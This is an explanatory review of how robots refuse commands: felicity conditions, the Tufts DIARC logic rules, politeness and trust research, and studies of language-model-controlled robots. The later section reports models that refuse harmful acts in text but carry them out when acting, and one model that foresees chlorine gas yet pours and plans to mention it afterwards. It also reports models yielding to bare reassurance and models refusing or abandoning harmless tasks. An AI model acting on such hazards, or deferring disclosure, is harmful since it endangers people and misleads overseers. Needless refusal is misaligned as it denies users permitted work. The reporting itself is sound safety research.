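# How robots refuse commands, and how the wording of a refusal affects trust

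## What a robot's refusal is and how studies measure people's response

Robots that take spoken commands sometimes have good reason to refuse one. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) describe an early demonstration from their laboratory at Tufts University, in which a person gave commands to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. The robot sat down and stood up when told to. When told to walk forward, towards the table's edge, it replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." The person repeated the command, and the robot objected that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the command again, and it walked. The robot was physically able to walk throughout, but it refused until the promise to catch it because its sonar had detected the drop.

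Researchers in human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people and robots deal with each other, ask when a robot should decline like this and how it should word the refusal. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) gives the examples of a household robot asked to carry boiling oil near children and a warehouse robot asked to lift more than it can bear. The person giving the command may mean no harm in either case. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) points out that people rarely give one another complete instructions, and a refusal often helps two partners discover that one of them has missed something. The robot at the table's edge learned after refusing that somebody was ready to catch it.

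### Directives and refusals

A directive is an utterance by which a speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. The term comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1976 classified utterances by what speakers do with them and counted orders and requests as directives. An utterance's grammatical form does not reliably show whether it is a directive. Schlöder (2014), in *Uptake, Clarification and Argumentation*, a thesis in logic, notes that "I think it's cold in here" has the form of a statement but can work as a request, such as to shut a window. A robot that recognised only imperatives would miss much of what people ask of it.

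A refusal is a robot's deliberate statement that it will not carry out a directive. Researchers also call it command rejection or noncompliance. A malfunction is not a refusal because the robot hasn't decided anything, as when it stalls in the hallway on its way to the kitchen. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) staged such a failure by programming a delivery robot to stop too far from the person it was serving and then apologise. Their 40 participants preferred apologies that the robot fitted to their apparent emotions. The study is about making up for a mistake, which a robot that refuses for good reason hasn't made.

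Refusal and inability can overlap. A robot that works out beforehand that it doesn't know how to do a task, and says so, has refused, because inability is a legitimate reason to refuse. Hardly anyone minds such refusals. Briggs and colleagues attribute people's unease to refusals based on who is asking or whether the act is right.

Silence does not count as a refusal, because a refusal is a statement. A robot that decides against a command may simply not act, or it may say "okay" and then not do it. Both responses avoid an awkward moment but leave the person with a false impression of the robot. Briggs and colleagues warn that pretended acceptance raises questions of deception and may reduce trust once people find out. They also worry about moral effects, since a robot that appears to accept a bad request can leave the impression that the request was fine.

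### Understanding a command without accepting it

A robot can refuse a directive only if understanding it and accepting it are separate steps. Briggs and Scheutz took this separation from work on human conversation. The psychologist Herbert Clark described how speakers build common ground, the things that both take for granted and know the other takes for granted. An utterance becomes part of common ground in four stages: the hearer attends to the speaker, perceives the utterance, works out its literal meaning, and grasps what the speaker intends. Clark called this last stage uptake.

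Schlöder objected that the word "uptake" covered two different events. He uses "weak uptake" for recognising what the speaker proposes and what it would commit one to, and "strong uptake" for taking on that commitment. His example is the request "Can you get the butter?" A hearer who replies "Salted or unsalted?" has not yet worked out what the words refer to. One who asks whether to bring it over is unsure what the speaker wants. One who asks why they should bring it understands the request but is withholding commitment, which is weak uptake without strong uptake.

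Schlöder and Fernández (2015), in *Clarifying Intentions in Dialogue*, tested whether questions about what a speaker intended can be told apart from questions about whether to go along with it in recorded talk. Two annotators sorted 338 candidate questions from role-played design meetings, and classed 53 as the first kind and 77 as the second. They agreed well on the third of the material that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The annotators were experts working from written definitions, so the result supports the claim that the distinction can be drawn, but is weaker evidence that ordinary speakers draw it.

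On Schlöder's account, a request obliges the hearer to grant or deny it, and only granting it creates an obligation to carry it out. A robot can therefore meet its conversational obligation by refusing a command, but not by ignoring it.

All of this also applies to the person. When a robot refuses, it is proposing to drop the matter, and the person may understand that proposal without accepting it. The person at the table at Tufts did this by saying "walk forward" again after hearing that there was no support ahead.

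### How a refusal threatens face

A refusal can sting even when the person accepts it. The usual account of why comes from *Politeness* (1987), in which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out to explain why speakers of different languages build polite sentences in such similar ways. Their explanation is based on face, the public self-image that people want to keep. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. The face threat of an utterance is the degree to which it damages either kind of face. Other scholars have disputed how well the scheme applies across cultures.

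Suppose a resident says to a delivery robot, "Open that parcel so I can see what my neighbour bought," and the robot answers, "No, you have no business looking in it." The refusal threatens the resident's negative face because it stops them from getting what they wanted. It also threatens their positive face because it implies that they should not have wanted the parcel opened. If the robot had blamed a jammed gripper, the parcel would still have stayed shut, but the robot would not have expressed disapproval.

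How much a refusal threatens face depends on power, social distance and the size of the favour as well as on wording. Briggs and colleagues expect the threat to be greater when there are onlookers, especially if they outrank the person who gave the command. A speaker who cannot avoid threatening face can still soften the threat, and Brown and Levinson sorted the ways of doing so into four politeness strategies.

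### Trust, compliance, legitimacy and liking

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a robot that could let them down. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires, which differ between studies. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked participants for a single rating from 1 to 7. Participants in *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) rated whether they could rely on the robot to do its job and, under a separate heading, whether it seemed to care about helping them. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people estimated how often the robot would be reliable, on a scale from at most a fifth of the time to more than four fifths. The same questionnaire also covers how friendly the robot seems and how pleasant it is to deal with, so a robot could score higher on "trust" just by being likeable.

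Some researchers split trust into cognitive trust, which concerns the robot's competence, and affective trust, which concerns the emotional side of the relationship. Both kinds also appear in how people describe trust themselves. In the interviews reported in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), 76 of 80 participants talked about cognitive trust and 68 about affective trust.

A person complies with a refusal by dropping the command, choosing another task, or accepting an alternative that the robot offers. (A robot that carries out a command is said to obey.) Compliance is an appealing measure because observers can count it.

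Perceived legitimacy is people's judgement that the robot was entitled to refuse or rebuke them. Researchers tend to measure it indirectly. Kuzmenko and Shvai asked how appropriate each reply was, and Briggs and colleagues asked whether it would have been permissible for the robot to obey. Neither question fully captures entitlement, because someone can agree that a robot should not look through a person's wallet and still think that a machine has no standing to tell people off about it.

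Likeability is how pleasant and friendly people find the robot. Briggs and colleagues measured it with five questions from the Godspeed questionnaires, a standard set in the field.

*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) gives good reason to think that the four don't always rise and fall together. The researchers presented people with encounters with an unfamiliar robot, then asked whether they would do as it said and why, without bringing up trust. In one of their online studies, 94% of 50 people said they would follow the robot to an assembly point during a fire alarm, 26% would hand over their ID, and 32% would unplug another robot's cable. The 94% may not reflect trust, because a typical explanation was that the person had no idea where else to go.

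Weerawardhana and colleagues use a test from John Lee and Katrina See, who study trust in automation. Under this test, an act reveals trust only if the person felt both at risk and free to choose. People may see no real choice in the fire scene, and they seem to have felt little risk in the cable scene. Only the request for ID had enough of both. The responses were mostly what people said they would do, and they concerned a robot's instructions rather than its refusals, so the percentages do not apply to refusals. The argument applies at least as well, because when the only robot in the room will not lift a crate, a person who gives up on the crate has complied with the refusal without showing whether they trust the robot.

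People can also like a robot less but rely on it more. A worker who hears a robot decline an overloaded crate may find the refusal tiresome, yet conclude that any load the robot does lift is safe. So far this is only reasoning, though Kuzmenko and Shvai's ratings show a milder split, in which people found one style of refusal the most trustworthy and a different style the most empathic. That is reason enough to be careful about reading a drop in likeability as a drop in trust.

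### How researchers study refusals

Briggs and Scheutz called their filmed exchanges a proof of concept. The exchange at the table's edge shows that a robot can refuse a command, but not how people respond to the refusal. To study people's responses, they planned to have online participants rate written scenarios and to run live sessions. Other researchers have added further methods.

In a rated-video study, participants watch a robot refuse somebody else and then fill in rating scales. Briggs and colleagues analysed the answers of 58 people who each watched four videos of a request and reply, in an order that varied between viewers. Everyone saw all four because, in earlier unpublished work, ratings had been hard to interpret when people had nothing to compare a reply with. Researchers can change only the wording between videos, so they can attribute differences in ratings to it. But the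 viewers are not the ones being refused, so they don't lose face or have their work interrupted.

Some studies use written scenarios instead of film. Kuzmenko and Shvai's raters read about a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate loaded beyond the robot's rated capacity, then judged several possible responses. Such scenarios are easy enough to produce that researchers can cover many situations. They show which refusals people approve of on reflection, but not how people would react to a real robot refusing them.

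Some researchers have people play games with a robot for points or money. A game can show what people choose when accepting a refusal means giving up points or money, although the stakes are usually small and players may treat the refusal as just another move in the game.

In a live session, a person is in a room with a robot that refuses their commands. Often a hidden operator controls the robot, which researchers call a Wizard of Oz set-up. Briggs and Scheutz used this set-up in experiments where people told a Nao robot to knock down towers of soda cans and it protested against knocking down one of them. Live sessions can show whether people actually back down, which ratings cannot. But when an operator makes the robot's choices, the session is not evidence that a robot could make them on its own.

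Simulations involve no human participants. Kuzmenko and Shvai built EED Gym, in which a learning program controls the robot and a set of equations represents the human partner. The partner's "trust" is a number that rises after safe outcomes and falls after harmful ones. Kuzmenko and Shvai set the size of these changes by fitting them to the ratings of their written scenarios. A simulation can run through hundreds of thousands of steps and show where a policy of refusing leads if the equations are right, but it cannot test the equations themselves.

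Several of the rated-video studies report Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under a rival hypothesis. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect of wording means the data are ten times as probable if wording matters as if it doesn't. Briggs and colleagues describe theirs with words such as "substantial" and "decisive", which on the conventional scale begin at about 3 and 100 respectively.

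## The conditions a robot checks before accepting a command

Briggs and Scheutz used felicity conditions to determine which commands a robot should refuse. Linguists use this term for the conditions that must hold before a hearer can properly accept a directive. Briggs and Scheutz listed five, and a robot should accept a command only if all five hold. If one fails, the robot can give that as its reason for refusing.

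### Five reasons to refuse

Suppose someone in a care home tells a robot to take the medicine trolley to room 12. Each condition could produce a different refusal:

| Condition | What the robot checks | Example refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | "I don't know how to move a trolley." |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it | "I can't, because my gripper is broken." |
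| Goal priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | "Not yet. I'm walking Mr Hall to lunch." |
| Social role and obligation | Whether its role obliges it to do this for this person | "I don't take instructions about medicine from visitors." |
| Normative permissibility | Whether doing it would break a rule or moral principle | "I shouldn't, because the trolley would block the fire exit." |

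The knowledge condition is whether the robot knows how to do the task. A robot that can learn shouldn't always refuse just because it doesn't yet know how. Briggs and Scheutz think it should also consider whether it could learn the task, who could teach it, and whether the lesson would take longer than the person expects to wait. The capacity condition covers both what the robot can do at the moment and what it can normally do. Neither a robot with a broken arm nor a robot with no arms can lift a tray, but the first could do it after a repair.

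Briggs and Scheutz's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* (*Scientific American*, 2017) describes a robot that accompanies an elderly woman to a park to show why social role matters. She dozes off on a bench, a prankster tells the robot to buy him a pizza, and the robot goes, leaving her alone. A robot can make a similar mistake by obeying someone it does serve. Briggs and colleagues give the example of a care-home resident who asks a robot to help in her room when it is supposed to stay in the common area.

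They also count it as a mistake in social reasoning when a robot, asked by a contractor for one more floor plank, rips a board off the neighbour's fence, because the robot has not understood who owns what. The harm comes from how the robot carries out the request, not from the request itself, so a robot that checked only the words of a command would miss it.

One condition is that the command is permissible. For example, someone might tell a robot to drive or walk off a tall cliff. An objection alerts the person if the command was a mistake, and a refusal may save the robot for its owners if the command was malicious.

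*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) sorts the five conditions by the grounds they give for refusing. It classes knowledge and capacity as objective or safety requirements, timing as practical, and role and permissibility as normative, meaning legal or ethical. The grounds affect how a person can sensibly respond. Arguing won't help if the robot's battery is flat, but a person may well know something that changes whether an act is wrong.

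### The rules for adopting a goal

Briggs and Scheutz programmed these checks into DIARC, the software architecture that controls their laboratory's robots. Its dialogue component interprets what people say and produces replies. A belief component stores facts and draws conclusions from them, and a goal manager holds scripts for actions and runs them. When somebody speaks to the robot, the dialogue component goes through four steps:

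1. It checks whether the utterance implies that the speaker wants the robot to do something.
2. It queries the goal manager for a way to achieve the result. If there is none, the robot says that it doesn't know how.
3. It queries the belief component about whether the robot should adopt the result as a goal. If not, it looks up the facts that stood in the way and builds a refusal from them.
4. It checks whether the adopted goal has failed. If it has, the robot gives the reason for the failure, or just says "Sorry, I cannot do that" if the goal manager has recorded no reason.

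If nothing goes wrong, the robot says "Okay." No separate step checks capacity, so the robot may detect a physical problem only at step 4, after it has adopted the goal.

Role and permissibility both belong to step 3, where the belief component applies a set of logical rules. In these rules, α is the robot, β is a person, and φ is the result that the person wants. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and ⇒ means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The main rule is:

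$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)\wedge\neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

The robot adopts a goal φ if it is obliged to bring φ about and is not permitted to refrain. The rule needs both conditions because obligations come from social roles, while permissions to refrain come from ethical principles. The robot can therefore be obliged to do what its supervisor wants and also be permitted not to do it, in which case the permission takes precedence and the robot doesn't adopt the goal. In standard deontic logic, the formal study of duties and permissions, the second condition would be redundant, because being obliged to do something means not being permitted to refrain.

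A single social role is enough to create an obligation:

$$\text{obl}_{R_1}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)\vee\dots\vee\text{obl}_{R_n}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

This rule adds obligations up without weighing them, so it cannot settle a conflict between two people who want different things. The demonstrations used two roles. The supervisor rule is:

$$\text{want}(\beta,\varphi)\wedge\text{isSuperiorOf}(\beta,\alpha)\wedge\neg\,\text{isAdminGoal}(\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{obl}_{R_1}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)$$

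If a person who ranks above the robot wants something, the robot is obliged to do it, unless it is one of the goals reserved for administrators. The administrator rule covers those reserved goals:

$$\text{want}(\beta,\varphi)\wedge\text{role}(\beta,\text{adminOf}(\alpha))\wedge\text{isAdminGoal}(\varphi)\Rightarrow\text{obl}_{R_2}(\alpha,\beta,\varphi)$$

A passing stranger satisfies neither rule, so the robot has no obligation to obey the stranger's command and can refuse it even if the act is ethically acceptable.

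The ethical side has one principle, which is about safety:

$$\text{unsafe}(\varphi)\Rightarrow\forall\alpha:\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi)$$

$$\exists\alpha:\text{hasEffect}(\varphi,\text{possibly}(\text{harmed}(\alpha)))\Rightarrow\text{unsafe}(\varphi)$$

Every agent is permitted not to bring about an unsafe result, and a result is unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot itself. The rules do not rank harms by severity, so a possible scratch on the robot's casing excuses it from a command as fully as a possible injury to a bystander.

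The belief component also needs to be told what causes harm. For the table's edge, Briggs and Scheutz wrote a rule about moving forward one metre. If *h* stands for "moving forward one metre could harm me", the rule is:

$$\text{ahead}(\text{noSupport})\wedge\neg\exists\,\text{exception}(h)\Rightarrow h$$

If there is no support ahead, the robot concludes by default that moving forward could harm it. It doesn't have to prove that no exception exists, but it drops the conclusion if it finds one.

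### The table's edge, step by step

When the person at Tufts first told the Nao to walk forward, the dialogue component interpreted the command to mean that the person wanted the robot to move one metre. The goal manager had a script for doing this. The person had the authority to give commands, so the supervisor rule obliged the robot to carry it out. The belief component contained no facts about a drop, so it could not infer that walking was unsafe. The robot therefore had no permission to refrain, and it adopted the goal.

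The walking script first switched on the robot's sonar sensors to look for hazards, and they detected no support ahead. The goal manager marked the goal as failed and stored in the belief component that there was no support ahead and that this was why the goal had failed. At step 4, the dialogue component found this reason and put it into words as "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead."

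So the robot had already accepted the command internally when it refused. Briggs and Scheutz's *Strategies and Mechanisms to Enable Dialogue Agents to Respond Appropriately to Indirect Speech Acts* (2017) describes a similar exchange in which the robot accepts aloud. When it is told "Go straight please," the robot says "Okay..." because its goal is still in progress, then apologises and refuses when the goal fails.

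When the person repeated the command, the robot now had a relevant fact stored. There was no support ahead and no known exception, so the robot concluded from the edge rule that moving forward could harm it. The act therefore counted as unsafe, which permitted the robot to refrain and blocked the main rule. As a result, the robot did not adopt the goal, and the goal manager never received it. The dialogue component then searched for a reason why the goal had not followed from the rules, found that the act was provably unsafe, and produced "But, it is unsafe."

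The two refusals come from different parts of the system, although they sound like the same objection. The goal manager records "No support ahead" when it stops an attempt. "It is unsafe" comes from reasoning about whether to make an attempt at all.

"I will catch you" gave the robot an exception to its edge rule. The drop was still there, and the supervisor's wish still created an obligation. But the robot could no longer conclude that moving could cause harm, so the act no longer counted as unsafe and the robot lost its permission to refrain. When the person said "Walk forward" again, the robot adopted the goal and walked.

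Briggs and Scheutz don't explain how the system recognises a promise to catch the robot as an exception to that particular rule, or why the walking script didn't stop again when the sonar detected the same drop. Presumably they wrote something into the script or the rules to allow for it.

### What the rules leave out

The edge rule covers one movement and one hazard, and somebody had to write it by hand. An example in the *Scientific American* article shows how much more a household robot would need. A distracted owner tells a robot to pour olive oil on the salad without realising the robot is still in the kitchen, and it pours the oil onto a hot stove. To refuse, the robot would need rules connecting oil, heat and fire, and it would have to notice there was no salad in front of it.

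The explanations were hand-written too. When a goal did not follow from the rules, a function searched prepared cases for one that fitted. Briggs and Scheutz wanted a more general method. They also acknowledged in the *Scientific American* article that their robot was "credulous". It accepted without evidence the promise to catch it, so a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table.

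Slavkovik and colleagues object that the process ignores the robot's own schedule, which a request might disrupt. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot declines to mop up a spill because another robot is due to clean that floor later. Goal priority and timing is one of the five conditions, so the objection is fairer as a criticism of the rules than of the list. The program has a slot for a goal's priority, but none of the published rules fills it or compares a new goal with one the robot already has. Slavkovik and colleagues also doubt that a robot should examine every command. They suggest checking when there is a trigger, such as a low battery or a command that interrupts another task.

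Briggs and Scheutz filmed two other kinds of refusal, one to avoid a collision and one because the speaker lacked authority. Like the exchange at the table's edge, these are demonstrations without user testing, and they don't show how often the robot would refuse wrongly in ordinary use.

### Authorisation and stated reasons

In *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022) describe how the Tufts system developed. They regrouped the conditions into four checks, which the robot makes in order: whether the speaker may instruct it, whether it is able to do the task, whether it has an obligation or permission to do it, and whether doing it would violate a norm. Timing became part of the check on obligations because a more urgent duty can outweigh a new command.

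The robot now checks authorisation first, and who is authorised can depend on the setting. A traffic guard may tell a robot to wait at a crossing but has no general authority over it. Scheutz and colleagues also want the robot to consider whether an unauthorised speaker might be right. If a stranger in a supermarket says that an aisle is blocked, it makes sense for the robot to take another one.

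Four filmed dialogues with autonomous robots illustrate the checks. In one, a person who is generally allowed to give commands asks for a mug. The robot has stored the fact that the mug belongs to someone called Ravenna, along with this rule:

$$\text{belongsTo}(X,Y)\wedge\neg\,\text{past}(\text{permitted}(Y,A,\text{did}(A,\text{use}(X))))\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{isProper}(\text{did}(A,\text{use}(X)))$$

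It is not proper for an agent to use something that belongs to someone else without the owner's permission. The robot can hand over an object only if using it is proper, so when it is told to hand over Ravenna's mug and she has not given permission, it refuses. It says that the mug belongs to Ravenna and that it needs her permission.

That reason consists of the two conditions on the left of the rule, translated into English. The main advance on the 2015 system is that the robot takes the reason directly from the rule that blocked the action, so it no longer needs a separate hand-written explanation for each case. People still write the rules by hand, but the stated reason is always the one that produced the refusal.

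Scheutz and colleagues distinguish explaining what led a robot to refuse from justifying why refusing was right. When someone asks their robot to squat, it explains that it doesn't know how, so the person teaches it the movements: raise your arms, crouch down, stand up, lower your arms. When asked again, the robot searches the new script for anything it can't do and answers that it doesn't know how to crouch. In another dialogue, the robot is holding a knife with its arms raised, and a person in front of it tells it to let go. It justifies its refusal by replying, "I should not release it, because releasing it is unsafe." The robot has worked out that the falling knife could hurt the person, but it leaves that step out unless someone asks. Scheutz and colleagues keep the reasons brief, following the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs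 and no more.

The remaining dialogue deals with the credulity problem. A person tells a robot to walk backward, and it answers, "I cannot move back because I do not have rear sensors." The person then assures it that the area behind it is safe. Such an assurance was enough in the dialogue at the table's edge, but this robot accepts facts it can't check only from people it has listed as trusted. It tells the person that it can't know the area is safe "because I do not trust you."

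Scheutz and colleagues recognise that this may offend. They suggest the robot could instead say that it can only believe facts from a specific set of people, which sounds less personal. They generally think that robots can be frank because they have no face of their own to protect, though they should still consider the listener's. Frankness can also be a security risk, because a robot that reveals whom it trusts shows an impostor whom to imitate.

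The 2022 paper, like the 2015 one, reports demonstrations rather than tests with users. Scheutz and colleagues call their methods very limited because a robot would ideally trace an act's consequences well beyond the immediate situation, but people don't want to wait while it does. They suggest that a robot that lacks time should either refuse if there is any chance of breaking a principle, or admit that it hasn't thought the command through.

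### When a language model decides

In 2021 Briggs and colleagues warned against generating a robot's refusals purely with neural language models such as GPT-3, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing. They argued that such models produce fluent sentences regardless of whether the result is accurate or moral. They also argued that people are so sensitive to the phrasing of a refusal that a robot needs an explicit model of how its words will come across. Scheutz and colleagues added a worry about honesty, because a neural network can't inspect its own workings and any reason it gives may be made up afterwards.

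Robot developers have since given language models much of this work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a robot model that reasons about safety before it acts and takes its rules for respectful dialogue from Google's Gemini models. Those rules are meant to prevent hate speech, sexual content and the disclosure of personal information, but they don't settle how harshly a robot should refuse someone. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), a model receives a written list of rules, called a constitution, and a view from the robot's camera. It judges whether an instruction breaks a rule, and its answer has fields for a reason and the rule's number. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) includes a test where a model classifies commands and words its own refusals. The sample answer to a command to push someone down the stairs is that it "intends to cause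 harm to a human".

In clear cases like that one, models now give accurate reasons, so the complaint about fluent nonsense is much weaker. The best evidence comes from *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026), which connected OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to a small robot arm. The harmful instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl, and chocolate on a cat's platter. Before the arm moved, Grover showed the model the camera images and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 times, and each time it named the harm and who was at risk. It agreed to all 15 harmless instructions used for comparison.

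But when the same model was controlling the arm and nobody asked that question, it attempted all 15 harmful instructions and completed four. The control program repeatedly requested the next movement towards the user's goal, and the only alternative was a "give up" option for goals that could not be achieved. In the terms of the Tufts system, the program had step 4, which deals with goals that fail, but not step 3, which decides whether to adopt a goal. Grover's extra question adds step 3. He tested it on recorded images rather than in a running robot, and the question itself prompts a model to consider safety, so it may work less well for dangers that emerge halfway through a task.

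Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found the same gap across seven models, which refused 73% of requests in text but between 18% and 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. The requests included stabbing a doll, putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. On a physical robot, six models refused in 18% of 612 trials when they commanded the gripper's position. Three of the six refused in 41% of another 252 trials, in which they set the joint angles.

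The models often did not recognise the danger. In the 174 runs where a model went along with the burner instruction on the real robot, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, though the same models cite those hazards in text. Some refusals rested on reasons that had little to do with the act. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll made before the robot moved, 35 depended on the possibility that it was a real baby. A robot that refuses because the doll might be a child may go ahead once someone points out that it's a doll.

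Other failures are harder to blame on perception. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six models ordinary instructions in scenes that contained a hidden hazard, such as a bottle of bleach that the robot was supposed to pour into acid. The models took the dangerous action in 14% of cases when they described what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase. Across all settings, the models had pointed out the hazard beforehand in 73% of the unsafe runs. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoned that the mixture would give off chlorine gas, then decided "I'll pour and then mention in the final report" what had happened.

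In the Tufts system, the same rule stops the action and supplies the words of the refusal. A robot controlled by a language model can describe a hazard accurately and still carry on, because nothing connects the description to the robot's movements. An accurate description is therefore weak evidence that the robot will hold back.

An initial refusal is also weak evidence that the robot will keep refusing. When a model declined, Alt had a scripted operator press it up to three times, starting with plain reassurance. After one model declined to put a Salmonella culture in a fridge meant for reagents, the operator replied that "the fridge is fine". In 74% of the runs where a model gave way, it did so after the reassurance alone. "I will catch you" at least addressed the danger of falling, but "the fridge is fine" doesn't show that the operator knows about the Salmonella. The 2022 version of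 DIARC might also accept a bare assurance, but only from a person it trusts.

Models can also be too cautious. The two OpenAI models in the study never gave in to pressure in 1,131 runs. But when they controlled the arm, they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. They also declined or asked a question in 84% of the runs where a safe way to do the task was available.

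The operator's lines came from a script, so no person received these refusals. The studies therefore don't show whether models choose wording that people will accept, which was the main concern in Briggs and colleagues' warning. Some evidence comes from chatbots. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how language models refuse, cites Wester and colleagues (2024), who found that users considered brief denials more frustrating and less useful than ones that informed or redirected them. It also cites Pattison and colleagues (2026), who found that models may decline to help people get round a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A robot that did the same could rebuke people for reasonable requests.

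The warning applied only to *purely* neural generation, and several recent systems combine a language model with explicit rules. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) introduces SafeGate, which checks commands before the robot acts on them and draws on international safety standards for machinery and personal-care robots. SafeGate identifies hazards and missing information in a command, then applies fixed rules to authorise, defer or reject the command. As in DIARC, a person can trace a rejection to a rule. However, the rules can only work with hazards the system has identified, so such a gate could still miss a compressed-air can that it mistook for something harmless.

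*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no rules with numerical penalties. The model estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, where "unsafe" includes instructions from people who aren't entitled to give them. The system then executes the instruction, asks a question or refuses, whichever has the lowest expected penalty. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. There is no penalty for executing a clear instruction or refusing an unsafe one.

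Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that an instruction is clear and a 10% chance that it is unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for executing it, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. If the chance that the instruction is clear falls to 30%, the expected loss is 1.7 for asking and 1.2 for refusing, so the robot refuses. A robot following the Tufts rules can't make this distinction, because any possible harm it can prove is enough to stop it.

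In tests with three small language models, Derner's system executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for simpler methods such as asking the model directly. The advantage shrank in unfamiliar settings, where the system's penalty was significantly lower in only about half of the comparisons. The system also needs eleven responses from the model for each decision, which could cause a long pause before the robot answers. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, not a robot's movements.

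DIARC can also work with a learned model. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes a simulated system in which DIARC handles the conversation and symbolic reasoning, and passes commands to OpenVLA, a neural network that turns images and instructions into arm movements. The researchers also read information from the network's internal layers and translate it into facts for DIARC's belief component. Hand-written rules could use these facts even when a neural network moves the arm, but they could still block only the dangers that their writers had anticipated.

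## Refusing one person because of another, and who may overrule the robot

Those tests involved acts that were dangerous in themselves, such as pouring bleach into acid. A robot can also have good reason to refuse a harmless act, because it works for somebody else. Briggs and colleagues imagine a robot that follows a stranger in the street who tells it, "Please follow me." The robot is then unavailable to the people it works for.

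Their case of the care-home resident who calls a robot away from the common area is harder, because the robot generally does owe her its help. By going, it may let down the other residents, though none of them may need anything at that moment. It would be refusing her for people who might ask later, and the only reason it could give is its assignment. Briggs and colleagues count going with her as a mistake. But she says "I need help in my room," which could mean a stuck window or a fall, and a robot that stayed without finding out which could make a much worse mistake. The assignment gives the other residents a claim on the robot's time, but whether it outweighs hers depends on what she needs.

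### A glass of water and a cardiac arrest

Slavkovik and colleagues describe a case where the comparison is easy. A patient asks a nurse robot for a glass of water. Another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and that patient's own robot is not close by. The nurse robot attends to the patient in distress instead of fetching the water.

Slavkovik and colleagues think a robot should weigh a request against its other responsibilities and consider whether another agent is more responsible for the task. If the second patient's robot were already at the bedside, the nurse robot might have no reason to refuse the request for water.

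The rules that Briggs and Scheutz published in 2015 lead to the same decision only with some additions. Suppose that patients rank above the robot, so that it has an obligation to do what they want. The patient in cardiac arrest cannot ask for anything, but the supervisor rule also covers wishes that the robot infers. The difficulty is the water. The robot may refrain from fetching it only if it can conclude that fetching it is unsafe. If *r* is the robot, *w* is the result that the first patient has water, and *c* is the patient in cardiac arrest, the reasoning has to run:

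$$\text{hasEffect}(w,\text{possibly}(\text{harmed}(c)))\Rightarrow\text{unsafe}(w)\Rightarrow\text{per}(r,\neg w)$$

When a robot carries a glass of water across a ward, the harm comes from its absence at the other bedside, not from the carrying. For the robot to refuse the request, a programmer would have to write a rule that treats leaving someone without help as an effect of fetching the water. The robot would then give the same explanation it gave at the table's edge, that the act is unsafe, and the patient might reasonably wonder whether something was wrong with the water.

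### Two ordinary requests at once

Now take away the emergency. One patient, *a*, asks for water, and another patient of equal standing, *b*, asks for a blanket. Let *k* be the result that *b* has a blanket. Neither request is one that the system reserves for administrators, so the supervisor rule applies to both:

$$\text{want}(a,w)\wedge\text{isSuperiorOf}(a,r)\Rightarrow\text{obl}(r,w)$$

$$\text{want}(b,k)\wedge\text{isSuperiorOf}(b,r)\Rightarrow\text{obl}(r,k)$$

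Nothing about water or blankets is unsafe, so the robot has no permission to refrain from either. It adopts both goals:

$$\text{goal}(r,w,P_1)\qquad\text{goal}(r,k,P_2)$$

*P*₁ and *P*₂ are the priorities of the two goals. If *P*₁ is higher, the robot presumably fetches the water first. But the published rules leave the priorities blank, so they establish only that the robot owes something to both patients, and the values that decide between them have to come from elsewhere. The rules also give the robot nothing to tell the patient who has to wait, because it builds a refusal from whatever fact blocked a goal, and neither goal is blocked here. The robot would answer "Okay" twice unless a goal failed straight away.

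A designer could set the priority by rank. Graduate students at the University of Toronto did roughly this in 2021 with Jeeves, a design for a home robot that followed the mother's priorities. But rank cannot settle a dispute between people of equal rank. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) quotes an objection from one participant in a poll about the design: "What happens when there are two parents and they disagree on things?"

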